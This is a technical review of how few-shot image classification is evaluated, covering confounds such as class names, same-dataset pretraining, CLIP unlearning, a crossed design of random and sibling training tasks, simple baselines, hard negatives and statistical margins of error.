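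The labels matter more when the test images are unfamiliar. On CUB, hiding them lowers the small network's accuracy by 9 points after training on other birds and by 16 after training on miniImageNet. Huang and colleagues see the same pattern in Meta-Dataset, where a network trained on ImageNet loses 17 to 30 points when the labels are hidden. That evidence is weaker because the network loses 18 points even on new ImageNet classes. The varying size of Meta-Dataset's tasks may account for much of the loss.

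### Other classes from the same dataset

Base and novel classes usually come from the same dataset, so a network tested on twenty new kinds of handwritten character has already been trained on hundreds of others in the same style. Someone with five scans of a rare disease may have no comparable collection to train a network on.

In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) measured the value of that practice. They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks (which learn how to compare embeddings) on eight datasets of handwriting, music notation, medical scans and photographs. They trained some networks on other classes from the test dataset, some on a different dataset, and some only on the support set.

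Training on the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 points over using the support set alone, compared with 23.75 points for training on a different dataset. The researchers call the 9.66-point difference an optimistic bias. But the difference was only 2.02 points on miniImageNet and 2.98 on CIFAR-FS, the two photograph collections that matter most to the question of random tasks.

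The average of 9.66 depends heavily on which other datasets are compared. For Omniglot, they range from other handwriting to medical scans. On 20-way 5-shot Omniglot tasks, training on Omniglot gave 61.7% accuracy, while the other datasets gave 53.8% on average and the best of them gave 72.6%. So part of the "bias" comes from training on unsuitable datasets. The researchers also devised a score that ranks datasets before any training, and the top-ranked dataset was typically within 1.37 points of the best one.

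The difference on miniImageNet may be larger than two points for stronger models. All images were 40 by 40 pixels, and the networks trained on 4,000 tasks. After training on Omniglot, they averaged 62.3% on its 5-way 1-shot tasks, while a Prototypical Network from 2017 had reached 96% on tasks with 20 classes. Training on miniImageNet's own base classes raised accuracy there by 10 points over using the support set alone. Because that gain was so small, training on those classes could hardly have beaten training on another dataset by much.

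In the study, further training on the labelled examples (the support set) raised accuracy by 7.69 points when the earlier training had used a different dataset, but by only 1.37 points when it had used the same one. With a single image per class, further training lowered accuracy by 0.45 points when the dataset was the same. A network that already has the right features gains little from adjusting its weights to five images, and may fit their incidental details instead.

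Class labels from another dataset helped very little. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also trained networks on tasks where each image was its own class and the support set contained distorted copies of it. After adaptation to the support set, these networks gained 27.71 points on average, compared with 27.97 for networks trained with real classes. So which classes appeared together in the training tasks can't have mattered much for what these networks carried over to a new dataset.

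### Scores without any examples

Multimodal language models have the further advantage of knowing the names of many classes. Wang and colleagues, whose method of asking about one pair of images at a time came up earlier, also tested the same models without support images, giving them only one photograph and a list of five class names. The table compares this with three kinds of 5-way 1-shot test, for one familiar dataset and one unfamiliar one. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

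| Dataset and model | No examples | One example, real names | One example, anonymised | Image pairs, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, InternVL3 | 99.1% | 76.2% | 22.9% | 94.8% |
| miniImageNet, Qwen2.5-VL | 97.2% | 88.1% | 23.0% | 97.0% |
| miniImageNet, Qwen3-VL | 99.1% | 85.3% | 21.4% | 94.9% |
| Arabic sign language, InternVL3 | 18.8% | 20.0% | 21.9% | 76.2% |
| Arabic sign language, Qwen2.5-VL | 20.7% | 59.3% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
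| Arabic sign language, Qwen3-VL | 21.3% | 68.4% | 28.1% | 72.6% |

InternVL3 classifies miniImageNet images almost perfectly with no examples. The classes are chosen at random, so it often only has to tell a malamute from an electric guitar. Adding a labelled photograph of each class lowers its accuracy to 76.2%, and anonymising the labels lowers it to 22.9%.

The model knew the classes beforehand, so its 76.2% accuracy doesn't mean it learned a good deal from one example per class. It can also tell the classes apart, despite the 22.9% result. When it compares the query with one support image at a time, still without names, it is right 94.8% of the time.

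Nearly all of InternVL3's and Qwen3-VL's answers had the required form, so bad formatting doesn't explain their low scores when class names were anonymised. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the models relying on class names over the support images.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on 1,000 random miniImageNet tasks with real class names. On novel classes, it then scored 98.9% with names but only 51.4% without them. The names alone were enough to solve almost every training task, so the model rarely needed to compare images. The names were an easy cue, much as colour is in random tasks. Still, accuracy without names had risen from 21.4%, which shows that the model learned something about using the support set.

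### Features that a model has but doesn't use

InternVL3 produced the image-pair scores and the near-chance scores with the same weights, and only the question changed. It must therefore have the features needed to separate miniImageNet classes, but it doesn't use them effectively when given the single long prompt. Similarly, label propagation on CLAP's sound embeddings corrected most of the prototype rule's errors.

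The position of the query image can also have a large effect. On yoga poses, hieroglyphs and sign language, moving it from last to first raised Qwen3-VL's average accuracy from 26.1% to 67.8% with anonymised labels, but lowered it from 75.1% to 70.2% with real names. These models process a prompt in order, so the representation of an image can depend on earlier images but not later ones. Putting the query first therefore lets the model use it when processing every support image. Wang and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the gain with anonymised labels, but they didn't test it.

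Some errors come from a bias towards certain answers. Wang and colleagues measured InternVL3's score for each option without the query image and subtracted it from the ordinary score. This raised accuracy on miniImageNet with real class names from 76.2% to 94.0%.

De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, looked for unused information inside a model. They gave Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter model, 3-way tasks from ten datasets with the invented labels "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip". With one example per class, it scored 34.4%, about the level of guessing. It scored 77.2% with two examples and 85.4% with five. From the one-shot score alone, the model would have seemed unable to learn from images at all.

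They then trained a simple linear projection for each layer to bring images of the same class together, without changing the model. In 3-shot tasks, a nearest-prototype rule on the projected values was right about 90% of the time at the best layer, while the model's own answers were right 82.4% of the time. They had trained the projection on many tasks from the same ten datasets, so some of the difference may come from the projection itself.

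Interventions give better evidence that the model uses this information, but doesn't use it fully. When de Senneville and colleagues removed the 15 most important directions of the projection from the model's internal state, 3-shot accuracy fell by 12.9 points. Removing 128 random directions lowered it by only 1.9. Doubling the strength of the 15 directions raised accuracy by 3.9 points in 3-shot tasks and by 7.5 in 1-shot tasks. The useful signal was present in 1-shot tasks but too weak to determine the answer, much like the outline score in model A.

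An object detector can also underuse its features. Islam (2026), in *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, gave a detector five labelled images each of ten similar gulls and terns. Retraining the part of the detector that finds and names objects gave an F1 score of 22.5 out of 100, where F1 counts both missed and false detections. A separate classifier on the same frozen backbone, using the detector's original boxes, scored 66.4. On ten cat breeds, the scores were 39.4 and 90.6. Islam used the test images to pick the best of seven such classifiers, which inflates the classifier's score but is unlikely to explain a gap of over 40 points. The low scores after retraining were therefore a poor guide to what the backbone had learned.

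### Where the examples do help

Arabic sign language is a much better test of learning from examples. All three models score at chance without support images, so any gain must depend on those images. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rises from 21.3% to 68.4% with one example per class and real names. InternVL3 stays at chance in a single prompt but reaches 76.2% with anonymised pairs.

Wang and colleagues tested five other unfamiliar datasets, of Lego bricks, industrial parts, yoga poses, hieroglyphs and flying insects. Across all six, one named example per class raised Qwen3-VL's average from 57.0% to 76.9% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 47.9% to 64.5%. InternVL3's average fell slightly, from 50.8% to 49.5%, although it reached 72.5% with named pairs.

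The contrast with the familiar datasets comes partly from how Wang and colleagues define novelty. They count a dataset as novel if models do badly on it without examples and clearly better with one example. The average improvement therefore shows that the models can learn from examples, which the results on miniImageNet had left in doubt, but not that examples generally help on unfamiliar images.

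More examples can still lower accuracy. On Lego bricks, industrial parts and yoga poses, Qwen3-VL averaged 73.9% with one named example per class and 50.2% with five, when all the images were in one prompt. When it was given image pairs and a word for the topic, such as "yoga pose", going from one example to five raised accuracy from 80.6% to 85.8%. The extra photographs contained useful information, but the model used it poorly when one prompt held 26 images.

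### Making CLIP forget

Choosing unfamiliar datasets is one way to reduce the effect of earlier knowledge. Another is to remove the knowledge. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, did this with CLIP, whose training data aren't public but almost certainly include the classes of the usual benchmarks. They looked for weights that mattered more to the dataset they wanted CLIP to forget than to the datasets they wanted it to remember. If $F_i$ measures how sensitive the classification loss is to weight $\theta_i$, the rule is

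$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_i^{\text{retain}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\, 1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } F_i^{\text{forget}} > \alpha F_i^{\text{retain}}$$

and all other weights stay as they are. The settings $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how many weights change and by how much. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that passes the threshold and matters four times as much to the forgotten dataset shrinks to a quarter of its value. Accuracy on five unrelated datasets fell by only about 3 points or less.

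Kravets and colleagues then retaught CLIP the forgotten classes from 1 to 16 labelled images each, using 13 published few-shot methods on seven datasets. Average accuracy was about 55 percentage points lower than with the original CLIP. The accuracy of CoOp, which learns better wording to put around the class names, fell from 71.4% to 15.3%. Better wording helps little once CLIP no longer connects the name with the right pictures. Their own method, SEPRES, which also learns an adjustment to each class's text embedding, fell by 19.4 points, to 56%.

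A model that has forgotten a class may still differ from one that never learned it. To check, Kravets and colleagues trained small versions of CLIP on ImageNet without any dogs, birds or vehicles, and compared them with versions that had learned these classes and then forgotten them. Most of the 13 methods scored low in both cases, which supports the forgetting procedure. The researchers consider the two settings similar for SEPRES too, but its scores differ a lot. On birds, it averaged 34.7% after forgetting and 17.5% when birds had never been in the training data. On dogs, it averaged 17.0% and 9.7%.

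SEPRES therefore seems to recover some knowledge that the procedure weakened but did not erase. With 16 images per class, it reached 76.9% accuracy on the full-size CLIP, probably in part by relearning. There is much less reason to suspect relearning in CoOp, which reached only 22.0% with the same images.

The 55-point fall measures how much these methods depend on CLIP's knowledge of the classes. The ordinary scores don't mislead every user by that much, because someone sorting photographs of common birds can rely on CLIP's knowledge and has no reason to remove it. Kravets and colleagues are concerned with other uses, such as emerging diseases or new kinds of harmful AI-generated images, where CLIP can't have been trained on the classes.

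### Larger and newer models

The models that failed with anonymised labels are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on three familiar and three unfamiliar datasets. With anonymised labels in a single prompt, it averaged 80.4%, compared with 27.8% for the 8-billion version. Asking about pairs raised the larger model's average to 87.8%, so the single prompt had left much less of its ability unused.

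Larger models are also better at using examples to correct what they expect to see. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues edited pictures so that the usual answer was wrong. For instance, when asked how many legs a three-legged peacock had, both small and large models often answered "two". The researchers then added 16 solved examples with other animals to the prompt, and did the same for colours, shapes, directions and positions.

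| Qwen3-VL version | Change on edited pictures | Change on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| 235 billion parameters | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

If the examples had only taught the models the format of the answers, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on one kind of picture. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the larger models could already detect the right answer in the pictures but relied too heavily on what they had learned about the world.

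Some of the gain may also have come from the examples revealing that strange answers were likely, since half of them, where possible, were edited pictures too. In the counting task, the two larger models became 6 to 7 points worse on normal animals, which suggests that they had become too likely to answer with an unusual number of legs. This can't explain all of the gain, though, because a model can't find the right unusual number without using the picture.

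Islam had a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, write a program rather than classify images itself. The program set the detector's weights for each new class from five labelled images. This gave an F1 score of 32.4 on the gulls and terns, compared with 22.5 for retraining. Knowledge of birds might have helped the model, but a fixed formula that Islam distilled from such programs scored 39.6 without using a language model. Scores at this level therefore don't require knowledge of the birds beyond what the detector's features and the labelled images provide.

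When a strong model classifies the images itself, hiding the class names may be a weaker test than it was for the small models. If the model can recognise a herring gull, it can work out from the support images that "Class 3" means herring gulls, and then classify the queries by species. The small models did not manage this on miniImageNet, since they could name its classes almost perfectly and would have scored much better if they had. A strong model could therefore score well on anonymised classes while learning very little from the examples.

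Unfamiliar images reduce this difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters on yoga poses, hieroglyphs and sign language. Its accuracy averaged 53.7% without examples and 85.6% with one anonymised example per class, so the model learned a good deal from the labelled images in these tests.

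## How should a few-shot evaluation control for these confounds?

No one seems to have tested in a single experiment whether easy training tasks make a model rely on shortcuts. Such an experiment would have to vary both the training tasks and the cues in the test images while keeping everything else the same. Most of the parts needed for it already exist. The natural starting point is Agarwal and Singh's comparison of random and sibling training. Researchers can then add controls one at a time, each to rule out a different explanation of the result.

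### Two kinds of training and two kinds of test

In a crossed design, researchers train one model on random tasks and another on sibling tasks, then test both models on both kinds of task. Comparing the two models on the same test rules out the test's ordinary difficulty as the explanation for any gap between them.

The two training regimes should differ only in which classes appear together. With Agarwal and Singh's 150 classes in 15 clusters of ten, researchers can reserve five whole clusters for testing. Sibling training then draws five classes at a time from one of the other ten clusters, which gives 2,520 possible sets. Random training on the same 100 classes has about 75 million possible sets, so a difference in results could come from the greater variety of sets alone. Researchers can rule this out by shuffling the 100 classes into ten arbitrary groups of ten and drawing each "random"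 task from within one group. Both regimes then have 2,520 sets and 450 pairs of classes that can appear together, and every class appears in 126 sets. The models should also use the same photographs, starting weights and number of training steps.

Both kinds of test task should use the same 50 held-out classes. Five classes from one cluster make a sibling task, and one class from each of the five clusters makes a distant task. Drawing the test classes at random would weaken the contrast, because a random 5-way task from this pool would contain almost two sibling pairs on average.

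### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment produced these accuracies, which are invented:

| | Distant test tasks | Sibling test tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random training | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Sibling training | 78% | 62% | 70% |

The main effect of the training regime is the difference between the two means, 70 − 65 = 5 points in favour of sibling training. The interaction measures how much that advantage depends on the test. Sibling training gains 12 points on sibling tasks and loses 2 on distant ones, so the interaction is 12 − (−2) = 14 points.

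The interaction alone can't separate a shortcut from a mismatch. If the model with sibling training had scored 73% and 57%, it would have lost 7 points on distant tasks and gained 7 on sibling tasks. The interaction would still be 14, but the main effect would be zero. Each model would beat the other on the kind of task it had practised, as we'd expect from a train-test mismatch. The main effect isn't enough either. Scores of 85% and 55% would also give a main effect of 5 points, but there would be no interaction, which would suggest that sibling training improves the model in general.

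In a simple model, let $a$ be the accuracy of random training on distant tasks, $d$ the accuracy lost because sibling tasks are harder, and $m$ the accuracy lost on an unfamiliar kind of task. Let $s$ be the further accuracy lost on sibling tasks because of whatever random training fails to teach.

| | Distant test tasks | Sibling test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random training | $a$ | $a - d - m - s$ |
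| Sibling training | $a - m$ | $a - d$ |

The main effect is then $s/2$ and the interaction is $2m + s$. In the invented results, $s$ is 10 points, $m$ is 2 and $d$ is 18. In the mismatch version, $s$ is zero and $m$ is 7.

This calculation assumes that a mismatch lowers accuracy equally in both directions. If it lowered accuracy by 12 points in one direction and 2 in the other, mismatch alone would produce the original table. Accuracy on ordinary images can't rule this out, so the experiment also needs to change the cues. Percentage points can also mislead when one score is close to 100%, because the model has little room to improve. A useful check is to repeat the calculation with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which here gives a main effect of 0.18 and an interaction of 0.61, both still positive.

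Because the two kinds of test are only the ends of a range, researchers should also report accuracy at several levels of coarsity, the WordNet measure of how far apart a task's classes are. They should sample real tasks of intermediate difficulty instead of mixing the two extremes. If random training teaches too few fine distinctions, its disadvantage should grow steadily as the classes become more alike. If the disadvantage appears only on tasks very similar to the sibling training tasks, a lack of practice is a more likely explanation. Researchers should also report worst-class accuracy alongside the score expected from guessing.

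### What very simple methods score

Baselines with little or no training measure how well simple cues work on a given set of tasks. The table compares their published 5-way scores with those of Prototypical Networks.

| Method | Omniglot, 1-shot | Omniglot, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Matching raw pixels | 41.7% | 63.2% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
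| Network trained only on the support set | 52.5% | 74.8% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Prototypical Network | 98.4% | 99.6% | 49.4% | 68.2% |

The pixel scores come from Vinyals and colleagues. The third row takes its Omniglot scores from *Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018), which also gives the Omniglot scores for Prototypical Networks, and its miniImageNet scores from *Unsupervised Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Image Classification* (2018). A network with no meta-training gets three quarters of the 5-shot answers right on Omniglot, but with one image per class on miniImageNet, it barely beats guessing.

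Rerunning baselines is better than copying them, because published results for similar baselines can differ. Vinyals and colleagues matched miniImageNet photographs using features from a network trained to classify all the training classes at once, and reached 36.6% accuracy in 1-shot tasks and 46.0% in 5-shot tasks. Snell and colleagues list 28.9% and 49.8% for a similar baseline on a different split of the classes.

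Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a colour-histogram classifier on miniImageNet or the other standard benchmarks, although colour is one of the cues that critics suspect most. Such a classifier is easy to add. *Deep Learning for Single-View Instance Recognition* (2015), which had one training image for each of 300 objects, describes one with 50 bins for hue and 60 for saturation. It compares two images by taking the smaller of their two values in each bin and adding these up. If one image is 60% blue and 40% grey and another is 50% blue and 50% green, they overlap by 0.5. The classifier gives the query the label of the support image with the largest overlap.

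An untrained network is a harder baseline to interpret. On 1,000-class ImageNet, *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) reports 10.3% accuracy for a linear classifier on features from untrained networks, against 3.4% on raw pixels. But in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), accuracy dropped to near chance when three or more layers had random weights. Part of that drop may be a training problem, since the network with three random layers did not fit even its training data. The baseline should therefore have the same architecture as the trained model, and researchers should average its accuracy over several random initializations.

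These scores show which cues are available in the tasks, but not whether a model uses them. If colour histograms scored 45% on distant tasks and 22% on sibling tasks, a model could benefit from colour in the distant tasks, but it might still recognise the objects by shape.

### Changing the cues and removing prior knowledge

To find out which cues a model uses, researchers have to test both trained models on the same tasks with matching and with swapped cues. FewSTAB does this by choosing photographs, and SpurAudio by mixing sounds with new backgrounds. If a swap lowered accuracy by 15 points for the model with random training and by 5 for the model with sibling training, the 10-point difference would be direct evidence that random training increased reliance on the cue. If both lost 10 points, sibling training might still have taught finer distinctions, but it would not have reduced reliance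 on the cue. The test should also pair the altered queries with an ordinary support set, to measure how much harder the alteration alone makes them.

Models with large-scale pretraining need three more controls, which rule out knowledge of the classes as the explanation:

- Without the support images, a model that learns from examples should fall to chance.
- Anonymised labels keep it from answering by name.
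- Repeating the experiment with training classes from another domain, such as animals before a test on mushrooms, shows whether a benefit of sibling training carries over to new kinds of image.

### Hard negatives

An evaluation can make a cue useless without editing any pictures by including hard negatives, which are counterexamples that share the obvious cue. If the examples of a class show people walking dogs, a picture of somebody washing a dog is a hard negative, while a picture of somebody peeling an orange is an easy one.

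*Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of such tasks. It is based on the Bongard problems of 1970, puzzles in which six pictures fit a rule and six do not. In the new version, six photographs show one action with an object, and six show other actions with the same kind of object. The model must decide whether a further photograph shows the first action. A model that recognises only the object gets 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

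The best few-shot method scored 55.8%, or 58.3% with hand-drawn boxes around the people and objects, while human testers scored 91.4%. Jiang and colleagues also built a program around a network that had learned all the actions and objects in advance, including those in the test. The program looked for an action that appeared in the positive photographs but not the negative ones, and scored only 62.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in recognising actions, and the low few-shot scores alone aren't evidence of a shortcut. A stronger test would also pair the same positive photographs and queries with easy negatives.

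Human scores help check whether some test problems are easier than others. Testers got 87.2% right when the actions and objects had both appeared in the models' training data, and 94.9% when neither had. Between the same two conditions, the best few-shot method's accuracy fell slightly, from 56.5% to 55.2%. If the problems with new actions and objects are easier, this small drop understates how much the method depended on familiar ones.

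Newer models have some of the features they need but don't always use them. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) compared vision-language models' answers on Bongard-HOI with those of a nearest-prototype rule applied to the same models' frozen image embeddings.

| Model | Model's own answers | Prototype rule on its embeddings | Own answers after further training |
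|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 52.1% | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| Pixtral | 57.8% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 56.5% | 74.1% | 84.2% |

Vompa and colleagues warn that newer software versions improve the Gemma baselines, so Gemma's gap may be smaller. Phi's near-chance score alone would have suggested that the model couldn't distinguish the actions, but a simple average of its embeddings scored 72%. Reporting the prototype rule's score next to the model's own is an easy way to check whether a feature is missing or just unused, though the prototype rule can also use incidental cues, such as the water around a dog in a bath.

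Another successor, *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025), tests rules about structure instead of actions, such as whether arrows point in the same direction. It uses an image generator to turn 54 older problems into 5,400 realistic ones. Four open vision-language models scored between 48% and 50% when they had to assign one picture to the correct side, and a simple similarity rule scored 52%. When the models instead chose the rule from a list, removing colour from the pictures left their accuracy about the same or raised it, so colour was not helping them.

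The similarity of the example pictures mattered more. The best model picked the right rule from 16 options in 62% of the problems with the most varied pictures and 50% of those with the least varied. If every example of "vertical" is a tree, "green" or "nature" fits the examples equally well. A support set like that doesn't contain enough information to identify the intended rule, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model. As another control, *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) gives models the rule in some tests and has them find it in others, which separates recognising a feature from working out which feature matters.

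These models are no longer the strongest, but some visual tests are still hard for current ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on intuitive visual reasoning. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. The benchmark doesn't use hard negatives, so it can't show whether shortcuts cause the gap.

### Controlling the distance between training and test classes

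A test can also be hard because its classes are unlike the training classes, even if they are easy to tell apart. Arnold and Sha (2021), in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning*, present a way to set this distance automatically. They average the embeddings of each class's images, then place a training centre and a test centre among these averages by minimising

$$J = -\sum_i \log \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\text{train}}(y_i) + p_{\text{test}}(y_i)\big) + \lambda\big(D(p_{\text{train}} \,\|\, p_{\text{test}}) - R\big)^2$$

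Here $p_{\text{train}}(y_i)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(y_i)$ measure how strongly class $y_i$ belongs with each centre, and $D$ measures how different the two distributions are. The first term groups the classes around the centres, and the second pulls $D$ towards a chosen value $R$. The 60% of classes that belong most clearly with the training centre become training classes, and the rest go to validation and testing.

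On miniImageNet 5-shot tasks, a Prototypical Network scored 69.7% with a random split, 66.6% with a split chosen to have a small distance between training and test classes, and 60.4% with one chosen to have a large distance. The distance also affected which methods did best. On the hardest split of CIFAR-100, a network with whole-class training scored 53.0% with frozen weights and 71.0% when it took five gradient steps on each new task. Frozen networks may therefore do worse on distant classes partly because they don't adapt.

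This method doesn't replace the crossed design, because it doesn't directly control how similar the classes within a task are and may change that similarity by accident. Arnold and Sha note that tasks are hardest when the test classes are both far from the training classes and close to one another. Researchers who use this method should measure and report the two distances separately.

Setlur and colleagues argue that evaluations should also compare performance on new tasks from the training distribution with performance on tasks with new classes. They tested models on new images of the base classes, using about 700 unused ImageNet images per class for miniImageNet. The ranking of methods often differed between the two tests. For example, training Prototypical Networks with more classes per task could raise accuracy on novel classes and lower it on base classes.

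In the crossed design, testing on new photographs of the base classes would help explain a failure. If a model trained on random tasks also does badly on sibling classes from the base set, unfamiliar classes can't be the reason. If it fails only on novel siblings, it may have learned the fine distinctions between its training classes without learning features that transfer to new classes.

Both tests also matter for choosing when to stop training. Researchers normally keep the version of a model that does best on validation classes, but Setlur and colleagues found that this lowered scores on the novel classes of FC100 by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Choosing by base-class tests worked better on some datasets and worse on others. Whatever the method, the validation tasks should include equal numbers of random and sibling tasks, or the choice will favour one training regime.

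### How large a difference is more than luck?

The usual margins of error in few-shot evaluation are often far too small. Researchers draw 600 or more test tasks, calculate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the accuracies, and, for 600 tasks, report $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{600}$. This treats the tasks as independent, but they share photographs. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with sampling that uses each photograph at most once. The table shows 5-shot results for a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings.

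| Test set | Test images | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.6 ± 0.5% | 84.0 ± 4.5% |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.8 ± 0.9% | 69.9 ± 5.6% |
| Birds (CUB) | 1,770 | 96.9 ± 0.3% | 97.2 ± 1.9% |
| Quick drawings | 7.7 million | 75.8 ± 0.7% | 75.5 ± 0.4% |

A 5-way 5-shot task with 15 queries per class needs 100 images, so the 840-image texture set can supply only eight tasks without reusing images. Drawing 600 tasks uses each image about 70 times. The narrow interval therefore describes what would happen with new tasks drawn from the same images, whereas the wide one estimates what would happen with new images, which is usually what matters. In very large sets, images are rarely reused, so the usual method is adequate.

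Giving both models exactly the same tasks recovers much of the lost precision. If $A$ and $B$ are the two accuracies on a task, then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

A task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so the accuracies of two models tested on the same tasks have positive covariance. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on traffic signs. With equal variances, pairing the tasks this way makes the interval for the difference 43% narrower. In 135 comparisons that didn't reuse images across tasks, separate intervals showed a clear winner in 57, and paired tasks did in 94. In one case, pairing reversed a result that had looked significant with the usual method. Lafargue and colleagues also recommend using fewer queries for small datasets, about five per class in 5-shot tasks instead of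 15, to leave images for more tasks.

Avoiding repeated images still leaves the choice of classes to chance. Setlur and colleagues took two models with a true difference of 0.5 points over 120 classes and compared them on random sets of 20 classes, the number in miniImageNet's test set. The worse model scored higher 15% of the time. When they used 160 test classes from a pool of 552, the models were never ranked in the wrong order in 100 draws.

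The crossed design is vulnerable in the same way, because its thousands of sibling tasks would come from only five test clusters, and one unusual cluster could produce the whole interaction. Researchers should report the result for each cluster and, if possible, use many more than five. They also need several training runs per regime. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, five runs per regime would give the interaction a margin of error of roughly two points. The hypothetical 14-point interaction would easily exceed that, but many of the published gains from better task sampling would not.

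### Costs and objections

Semantic distance between classes differs from visual distance. Arnold and Sha built class hierarchies from the embeddings of three networks and compared them with WordNet. On average, the three hierarchies differed from one another by about 2 steps per pair of classes, but they differed from WordNet by more than 8. Traffic lights and theatres were close together in the embeddings, apparently because both contain a lot of red, while orangutans and macaques were far apart.

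Measuring similarity with a network instead is unreliable if the network relies on colour, as with the red theatres. The "similar" classes will then be those that share a colour, and the test will depend on the cue it should control for. It is safer to report results by both measures and check whether the conclusion holds for tasks that both rate as similar.

Selecting hard tasks by one model's errors can make a comparison unfair to that model. Suppose two models each answer 80% of queries correctly and make unrelated errors. On the queries that the first model got wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Real models' errors overlap more than this, and the hard support sets of Hard-Meta-Dataset++ lowered the accuracy of many networks besides the one used to select them. But *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026), which collects a model's errors to use as examples in its prompts, builds a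 separate collection for each model because their errors differ. A fair test should select its tasks using models that aren't being compared.

The hardest tasks may also be those with wrong or ambiguous labels. Jiang and colleagues had to merge labels such as "scratch cat" and "pet cat", which look the same in a photograph. They then gave each test problem to three people and discarded the 2.5% that all three got wrong. This filter misses most ambiguous problems, because when people can only guess, all three will be wrong just one time in eight. If every discarded problem was ambiguous in this way, about 20% of the original test was too, and people who made no other mistakes would score about 92% on the problems left after filtering. They actually scored 91.4%, which is close, but carelessness could explain the same score, so the true share of ambiguous problems may be much lower.

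Pawlonka and colleagues measured the effect of bad examples using generated pictures that their reviewers had rejected, which made up 30.2% of the total. Putting one rejected picture next to one good one on each side of a problem lowered the four models' accuracy by 3.9 to 8.6 points. Many of the effects that this kind of evaluation tries to detect are no larger than that, so people should check the most difficult tasks before anyone interprets the errors.

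The full protocol also requires a lot of training. Training two few-shot methods under random, sibling and mixed regimes, with five runs of each combination, produces 30 models before any change of dataset. That is practical for the small networks in most of this literature. For a large vision-language model, researchers usually can't repeat the original training at all. They can still swap cues, remove the examples and use hard negatives, but these tests can't determine whether easy training tasks caused the model to rely on a cue, only whether it does.
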